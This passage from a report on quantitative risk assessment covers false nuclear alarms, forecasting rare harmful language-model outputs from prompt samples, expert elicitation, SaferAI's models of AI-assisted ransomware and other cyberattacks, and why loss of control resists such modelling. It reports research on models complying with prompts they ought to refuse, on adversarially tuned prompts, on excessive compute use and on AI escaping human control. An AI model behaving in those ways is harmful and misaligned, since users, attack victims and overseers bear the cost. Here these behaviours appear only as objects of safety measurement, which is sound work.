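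One of the omitted ways is a false alarm, which Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). Their initiating event is a warning system's false indication of an attack. American records from the late 1970s and early 1980s show an average of more than a hundred alarms a year serious enough for officers to hold a conference about them. The branches cover whether further checks rule out the alarm, whether it comes during a crisis, and whether leaders launch in response.

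Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated the annual probability of a nuclear launch in response to a false alarm. Their 90% range was roughly 0.02% to 7% if such a launch could happen at any time, and roughly 0.001% to 5% if it could happen only during a crisis. The top of the first range is about 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is about 5,000 times the bottom. False alarms are frequent, so their rate at the start of the tree is well known, but none has ever led to a launch, so the probabilities at the end of the tree rest on assumptions.

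These models are most useful for comparing remedies. Halving the number of serious false alarms would halve the modelled risk, whether that risk is 0.02% or 7%, as long as the later branches stay the same. But neither model can establish that the risk is acceptable, and there is no failure in the history to show which end of the range is closer to the truth.

### Extrapolating rare behaviour

Researchers can give an AI model many different prompts and measure how close each comes to causing a failure, which provides evidence they can't get from nuclear crises. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain why this matters in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompts, but ten billion prompts in everyday use would include about a hundred.

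Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast the worst prompts from a smaller sample. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may still have a p of 0.001. They then convert p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Among the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share S with a score above ψ often falls in nearly a straight line:

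ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to rarer prompts. Because the line is straight, −ln p for the worst prompt is multiplied by a constant (0.67 in this invented example) each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts, and the others come from the line.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | p for the worst prompt |
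|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.39 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 4.95 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 3.32 | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.23 | 11% |

The model may never have failed during this test, but the forecast is that one prompt in 100,000 would make it fail about 11% of the time.

When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample size and model, 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The larger samples were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones, and both came from the same source of prompts. Everyday use can involve a greater increase in scale and a different mix of prompts, especially when adversaries adjust their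 prompts to the model.

Most of the forecasts also estimated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute, rather than of harmful answers in general. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses this limitation with importance sampling, which makes harmful answers more common in the sample and then gives each one less weight to compensate. If sampling makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. This requires far fewer samples, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

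Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the extrapolation on real prompts labelled toxic in a public collection of chats. The behaviour was an answer that begins with an offensive word. With only 44 prompts to fit the line, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which is the dangerous direction for an error. At the sample size where each model's forecast was worst, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast. This test covered only one behaviour and was harsher than the original, which used at least 100 prompts.

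One likely reason is that a small sample can lack a whole category of dangerous prompts. If 0.32% of prompts use an unusually effective attack, a random sample of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none, in which case the line describes only the ordinary prompts. A sample of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Even a large sample doesn't solve the problem if it comes from slightly different users. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases.

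They propose training the model itself so that the line fits better. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, but the language models were small, and training first requires a large set of scored prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead searches for severe failures while tracking how probable they are under a chosen distribution of prompts. It applies the method to excessive use of computing resources in twelve models. The relevance of the result still depends on how relevant the chosen distribution is.

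For an event tree, extrapolation can estimate e, the probability that a model takes a harmful step in a defined kind of situation, but not the number of such situations or the chance that a safeguard works. It is also much better developed for single answers than for agents that work for hours and can take hundreds of dependent actions in one session.

### Asking experts

When no relevant data exist, analysts ask experts for estimates. In a structured elicitation, a facilitator first defines the quantity precisely enough that an observer could later check it. For example, the facilitator might ask "In what share of attempts will an intruder who has one employee's password reach the payroll database within a week?" because "How likely is a serious attack?" is too vague. The experts receive the same background evidence, and each privately gives a low value, a median and a high value. They then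 compare reasons and may revise their answers before the facilitator combines the estimates.

The method used to combine experts' estimates can matter more than any single estimate. If three experts put a probability at 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001, the ordinary average is 0.0034, about 34 times the geometric mean of 0.0001. The ordinary average is close to a third of the highest estimate because the two lower estimates add very little to it, but they have much more influence on the geometric mean. Reporting only one of these averages would hide the experts' disagreement, so an analyst should also run the tree with each expert's values.

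The facilitator can test the experts' calibration with questions whose answers only the facilitator knows. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. An expert whose ranges contain only 10 is overconfident, and the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives such an expert less weight. Overconfidence is the most common problem. People also stay too close to the first number they hear, so experts should answer privately before they hear other answers. They also overestimate the probability of events they can easily recall. An elicitation held the week after the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have given higher probabilities than one held a month before it.

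Jackson and colleagues describe further difficulties with AI. Few people know both a field such as biosecurity and how AI systems work in practice. Some general forecasters have matched specialists on certain questions, but nobody has shown that they can do so for a technical step in a cyberattack. Language models that simulate experts are cheap and always available, and SaferAI has tried them alongside people. But their answers reflect their training data, and using AI models to estimate how dangerous AI models are is circular. Experts of every kind also struggle to give informed answers without data from tests and incident reports.

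The lack of feedback is harder to fix. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts they can tell whether it rains about 30% of the time when they say 30%. Experts on catastrophes don't get that feedback. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a certain disaster at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. After ten years without the disaster, the evidence favours the lower figure by a factor of only exp(0.1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.09. Good results on test questions don't show that an expert's estimates for catastrophes are reliable either, because someone can be well calibrated on how long a software repair takes and badly calibrated on events that have never happened.

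Expert elicitation is still better than an analyst's private guess because it records the experts' ranges and reasons, so others can challenge them. It can supply a value for any branch, including those that cannot be estimated from precursors or by extrapolation. This is also a danger, because a tree full of elicited numbers looks as complete as one built on data.

### What better reporting could add

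The easiest improvement would be to publish exposure alongside failure counts, including counts of zero such as METR's. Developers could also pool their results. Three companies with a million comparable failure-free runs each could together support an upper bound of one failure per million runs, compared with three per million for each company alone. They would have to describe test conditions in the same way, and Jackson and colleagues found no standard template for doing so.

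Reports of precursors would help most if they recorded where each sequence stopped and what stopped it. A developer could then count how often agents reach an open connection, attempt an attack or get past a monitor, and replace elicited values for those branches with observed ones. If reports also recorded whether the developer had already listed each route, analysts could estimate how complete the lists are for common incidents.

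Incident reports from last year describe a different model from next year's, and they can't be used to predict techniques that attackers have yet to invent. They also provide no data on a branch that no sequence has ever reached. If experts' estimates of the probability of a tree's last branch range from 0.01 to 0.5, F remains uncertain by a factor of 50, even when every earlier factor is known exactly.

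## Quantified models of AI risk built this way

SaferAI, the risk-management non-profit, has tried to put a number on every factor in such a tree, including those with no failure data. In December 2025 it published models of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage from each kind as

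damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success.

The first two factors multiply to f, the number of attempts a year. The probability of success is a product over the steps of the attack, so the first three factors together give F, the number of successful attacks a year. The last factor converts F into dollars.

The models don't separate escalations from interruptions. For example, attackers can run malicious software on a victim's machines only if they have the skill and the antivirus program misses the software, but the models use one probability for both conditions. An analyst who wants to know the effect of a better antivirus program therefore has to estimate the probability of the whole step again.

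The nine scenarios are a small selection from the 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack that SaferAI's lists allow. The researchers picked realistic combinations that have been common in the past or in which they expected AI to help. The sum of the nine results is therefore not an estimate of all cyber damage.

### A ransomware scenario without AI

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so criminals can demand money to unlock them. In the scenario Murray and colleagues document most fully, groups of about ten criminals attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, then steal and encrypt data, so they can also threaten to publish it.

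The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who get no significant help from AI. They started from roughly 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger criminal operators. They assumed that about 200 are groups of the right size, that 40% of those attack companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the rest get in through flawed software. That leaves about 10 groups, with a range from 1 to 40. Sources disagree on how many attackers both steal and encrypt data, and the researchers chose 40%. Other surveys found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though some of those cases may not have involved encryption. A share of 90% would raise the count to 21 groups.

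The researchers estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. They got about 150 from the working time of ten people, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the assumption that a group needs one paid ransom a month. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the estimate from working time.

The last two calculations estimate the number of attempts by dividing a number of successes by an assumed success rate of 10% per attempt. The model then multiplies the attempts by its own success rate of 6.4%. Using 6.4% in the two calculations would have given about 550 and 625 attempts. If the same rate were used in both places, it would cancel out, as it does in the tree built from Anthropic's review.

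The records of past successes are also ambiguous. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. Murray and colleagues treat this as one person's successes and multiply it by ten to get a group's, yet they treat many affiliates as whole groups when they count groups. If a LockBit affiliate is a group, three or four successes a year at a 10% success rate mean only 30 to 40 attempts, and the estimated damage falls by a factor of at least five. The convictions of two individual affiliates, with at least four and six successes a year, support the researchers' reading of an affiliate as one person.

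An attempt succeeds only if it passes every step in the table. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and each probability is conditional on the previous step having succeeded.

| Step | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the attack | 100% | 100% |
| Get into the network | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Run malicious software | 50% | 20% to 90% |
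| Gain wider access rights | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Explore the network | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Reach other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Collect data | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60% to 90% |

The most likely values multiply to 6.4%. The product would be 0.1% if every step were at the low end of its range and 43% if every step were at the high end. Most of these values are judgements that partial statistics support only loosely. For example, the researchers found no figures on how often attempts to exploit flawed software succeed.

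A full event tree would also show the outcomes of attacks that fail late. With these values, about 1.6% of attempts, or 32 a year, steal data but fail to encrypt anything. The model treats them as failures that cause no damage, although the criminals could still threaten to publish the stolen data.

Each successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, of which $650,000 is for recovery. The other $165,000 is the expected ransom, since the researchers assume that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. That average is weakly supported. A 2025 survey reported $106,000, which the researchers assumed was a median, with a mean about five times as high. But using $106,000 instead would lower the damage per successful attack by only 16%, because most of the cost is recovery.

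The whole baseline is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year,

with F equal to 128 successful attacks a year.

Murray and colleagues compared the ransom part of this result with outside data. The ten groups, which have 100 members in total, would collect about $20 million in ransoms. Scaling that up to the roughly 3,000 people who may work as affiliates gives $600 million, against $813 million in recorded ransom payments worldwide in 2024. Agreement to within a factor of 1.4 is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't test the recovery costs, which are four fifths of the damage. It also doesn't test the number of attempts and the success rate separately, because a model with half the attempts and twice the success rate would predict the same ransom total.

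### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Almost no data exist on how much AI changes these factors, so SaferAI asked experts to infer the change from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. In BountyBench, a model has to find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, the expert assumes that it is the hardest one an AI model can solve and that the criminals have full use of the model, then estimates the factor in question. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) count a task as one the model can solve if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. They also ask experts to consider what else such a model could probably do, because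 the criminals won't be solving benchmark tasks.

BountyBench is a natural guide to the chance of getting into a network, but some of the other links between tasks and factors are weak. The researchers used Cybench to estimate the size of the ransom. They reasoned that its cryptography tasks indicate how well a model could help with encryption, but conceded that both benchmarks may have little to do with ransoms. The method also assumes that a model that solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones, which isn't always true of real models.

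SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only the ransomware scenario. It had ten factors with five tasks for each, so each expert had 50 sets of estimates to make per round. To save time, the researchers kept the baseline value for any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

The study followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a structured elicitation method in which experts give private estimates before and after a discussion. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those limits. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, led the discussion online.

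The researchers fitted a curve to each answer. For quantities such as the number of groups, they used a PERT distribution, which has a lower limit a, a most likely value m, an upper limit b and a mean of

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

With limits of 2 and 60 and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 17. A long upper tail therefore raises the expected damage well above the product of the most likely values.

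For each run, the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's answers, which preserves part of the dependence between factors. Suppose one expert expects 5 groups and a 5% success rate, while another expects 20 groups and 15%. With 100 attempts per group, they predict 25 and 300 successful attacks, an average of about 163. Picking an expert separately for each factor would give an average of 12.5 × 100 × 0.10 = 125. The simulation still draws the factors independently within one expert's answers.

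### What the experts disagreed about

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the task. Part of the difference may be due to scale, because a probability that starts at 60% cannot double, whereas the number of groups has no upper limit.

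Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as they arguably should if the others had the same information. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts, with an average of 0.38, so some made little allowance for being in a minority. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of its difficulty.

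Estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. This may be because BountyBench is more informative about real attacks, or just because the five tasks chosen from it cover a wider range of difficulty.

### Simulated experts

Human estimates for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so SaferAI also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts with different backgrounds, including a network defence specialist and a malware analyst. SaferAI instructed each simulated expert to consider the difficulty of the task, the baseline and the likely effect of AI. The researchers used only one round of estimates because a second did not improve them, and a human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

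On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. This support is weaker than it seems because both groups started from the same baseline. With AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely value for the probability of getting into the network was 66%, compared with a baseline of 60%. Repeating the baseline without adjusting for AI would have given a value only 9% below theirs on that step, and even closer to theirs on three of the other four steps they estimated.

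The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower than the human experts', by as much as 70%. If the estimates for both the number of groups and the attempts per group are 70% lower, their product is lower by a factor of about 11. Such differences can explain why the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. There is no way yet to tell whether the human or simulated estimates are closer to the truth.

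The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but this may only be because one model played all five roles, so their opinions were not independent. In some cases, they predicted less help from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though their instructions said that such a model could also solve the easier ones.

### What AI adds to the ransomware scenario

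SaferAI published the simulated experts' values for the ransomware scenario at two levels of AI capability. The first is the best performance in October 2025, when the leading systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second is an AI that solves both benchmarks completely. The table shows results calculated by multiplying the most likely values, as for the baseline, and using the baseline probability for any step without a new estimate.

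| Factor | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Damage per year | $104 million | about $250 million | about $560 million |

Each factor changes modestly, but together they multiply the damage by 2.4 at the first level and 5.3 at the second. Models in 2026 are probably closer to the second level, given how easily GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range. Beyond that level, the method cannot distinguish between models, because they would all get the maximum score.

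In the published simulation, the most likely total for AI of late 2025 is $103 million, compared with a baseline of $102 million. The closeness of these figures doesn't mean that AI adds nothing, because they are different kinds of estimate. The baseline comes from simple multiplication, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a very skewed distribution whose mean is far higher. The 90% range of that distribution is $9 million to $1.7 billion. At the higher level of AI, the peak is $196 million and the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion.

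The models can also divide the increase among the factors. Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. When the factors simply multiply, each one's share is

ln(its increase) / sum of the logarithms of all the increases,

with absolute values in the denominator in case a factor falls. For AI of late 2025, the table gives 57% of the increase to the probability of success, 21% to the number of groups, 13% to the damage per success and 9% to the number of attempts. The researchers applied the formula to means instead of most likely values, so their own shares differ.

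### Results for all nine scenarios

In the models, AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage from phishing by amateurs rose most, because the simulated experts rated existing AI models as already able to help research victims and write personalised emails. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per actor was not the main cause in any. The benefit to attackers didn't consistently rise or fall with their skill.

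Two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, showed a decrease. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause, so at least part of the apparent decrease is an artefact. The simulated experts tended to give narrow, symmetric ranges even where the baseline had a long upper tail. For example, a baseline factor that runs from 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10 has a PERT mean of 23.5. An estimate of 12, with a range of 8 to 16, raises the most likely value but roughly halves the mean, to 12.

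Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI lets attackers move up to larger and better-defended targets. The models gave no clear sign of this for ransomware. For attacks on infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more for large facilities than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. A regulator might, for example, require the 95th percentile of annual damage to stay below $2 billion. In the ransomware scenario, AI of late 2025 would pass at $1.7 billion and the more capable AI would fail at $2.9 billion. But if the simulated experts' quantities are too low by even a small part of the possible 70%, both would fail. Murray and colleagues think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. Those results also need care, because the artefact that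 reversed the direction of change in two scenarios could have distorted the ranking of the others.

The human review offers some reassurance about the baselines. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe altering three of twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This shows that the expert read the numbers critically, but the test involved only one reviewer and is weaker evidence that a reviewer would catch unintentional errors with plausible reasons.

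### Asking for the total instead

An alternative is to show experts a new AI model and everything known about its abilities, and ask them directly how much damage it will cause in a year. There are good reasons to think this would give a more accurate total. When attacks become more profitable, more criminals attempt them. Companies that lose more money spend more on defence, governments may intervene, and the easiest targets run out. Experts estimating the total can account for all of this, including effects the formula has no factor for.

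These reactions can matter more than any single step. Suppose AI doubles the success rate, and companies respond with better defences that halve it. If nothing else changes, the damage is the same as before. If the temporary profits have also tripled the number of attempts, the damage is three times as high. A model that includes only the doubled success rate would predict twice the damage in both cases.

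SaferAI's method captures some of this, because experts consider whether AI will draw in new attackers. But SaferAI holds defences constant, reasoning that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be reasonable for a few months after a model's release, but it is much less so over several years.

One argument for estimating each factor separately is that experts find narrow questions easier. An expert who estimates the total directly has to combine the number of criminals, their success rate and the cost of recovery in their head. Some older research on elicitation supports breaking questions up, though it long predates such questions about AI. The methodology paper also gives the opposing argument that a detailed model inevitably misses some routes to harm that an expert would have allowed for implicitly. Experts may also imagine a different kind of attack at each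 step, in which case the product of their answers describes no attack that could really happen.

Experts also agree more easily on narrow questions, but that is a poor reason to prefer them. If experts agree about every factor but would still disagree about the total, they disagree about how the factors combine. Whoever wrote the formula has then settled that disagreement without disclosing it. Some disagreement about totals does come from experts interpreting broad questions differently, and precise questions help with that.

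The better argument for the detailed model is that it shows where the risk comes from. A company can't tell from an estimate of $250 million a year whether to spend its money on backups or on keeping intruders out. The detailed model can at least suggest an answer. A critic can also challenge one input, as with the LockBit affiliates, without rejecting the rest. The model could include dependence between the factors, but only through correlations that experts might estimate badly.

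To find out which of the two methods is more accurate, researchers would need to give the same evidence to two randomly chosen groups of experts, ask one for totals and the other for factors, and check both sets of answers against what happens. Comparing the answers only with each other would show just that they differ. The questions would have to be ones whose answers will be known soon, such as how many companies of a certain size will report a ransomware attack next year. Twenty independent questions could reveal a large difference, because if the two methods were equally good, one of them would come closer on at least 15 of the 20 only about 4% of the time.

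SaferAI intends to collect both kinds of estimate, but the cost of experts' time has held it back, and nobody seems to have run the full comparison for AI risk. Until somebody does, a direct estimate deserves at least as much weight as the product in judging whether the total is acceptable. The detailed model is more useful for deciding which step to defend.

### Coarser and narrower methods

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI with far fewer numbers. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, their formula has three factors:

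P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

An assessor assigns the result to a likelihood band that spans orders of magnitude. If the factors are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01, for example, the probability is 0.0009, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The assessor then combines the band with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to find one of ten risk levels.

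The tenfold bands avoid false precision and suit risks that experts can estimate only to within an order of magnitude, but they also hide changes that matter. For example, the ransomware scenario's increase by a factor of 2.4 would move a risk into the next band only about 38% of the time (log₁₀ 2.4), if the risk were equally likely to start anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale.

The formula also doesn't measure how often misuse happens. Its second factor is the probability that misuse happens at all, so once misuse is practically certain, the factor is 1 whether there are ten criminal groups or a thousand. This matters little for a catastrophe that could happen only once, but for ransomware the formula could not distinguish between 128 successful attacks a year and 12,800.

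Two other approaches estimate only part of the sequence. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), some of them at Google DeepMind, looked for steps that account for at least 10% of an attack's total cost and measured how much AI reduces the cost of each. This identifies where AI helps attackers most, but not how many more attacks succeed. Halstead and Righetti (2025) instead assume a test result, such as AI raising by ten percentage points the share of science students who could make a dangerous virus, and estimate how much more likely a deliberate epidemic would become. This is useful for deciding in advance how to respond to a test result, but it leaves out the probability of getting that result.

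### Why loss of control is different

The methodology paper lists loss of control among the risks that SaferAI's approach should eventually cover, but for now SaferAI is using a much more qualitative method for it. In cyber security, researchers can describe plausible attacks using past cases and a well-established catalogue of steps. They have neither for loss of control, so most of the uncertainty is about which paths exist, and estimating each step precisely would not reduce it.

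An AI system escaping human control also has no baseline, because it cannot happen without AI. Ransomware does exist without AI, and its victims and costs are known, so experts can start with 10 groups and estimate how AI changes that number. For loss of control, they would have to estimate the absolute probability of every step, as in the bow-tie preprint, with no earlier rate to check their estimates against.

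### Adding observed incidents

SaferAI's models use incident data in their baselines, including data on LockBit's victims, recorded ransom payments and surveys of recovery costs, but not in the part that represents AI. The methodology paper explains that reports of AI incidents were too scarce for quantitative analysis and may reveal little about newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real cases in which people tried to use AI in cyber attacks, but they used them to find typical patterns of attack, not to estimate rates. No model published in 2026 seems to have used observed AI incidents in a tree of this kind to estimate annual damage.

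Incident data could test the ransomware model's prediction. The model's most likely values imply 128 successful attacks a year without AI, about 270 with late-2025 AI and about 590 with AI that solves both benchmarks. Chance variation in a count of 270 is only about 16 either way, so one complete annual count would easily distinguish between the three cases.

The count would have to be nearly complete, though. If victims reported only half of the attacks, 270 attacks would be counted as 135, close to the prediction without AI. Ransom amounts are an even less reliable guide. In one survey that Murray and colleagues cite, the average ransom rose by a factor of 2.6 in a single year, slightly more than the model's estimate of AI's entire effect. Counting only attacks in which investigators found evidence of AI would be more informative, provided they looked for it equally hard every year.
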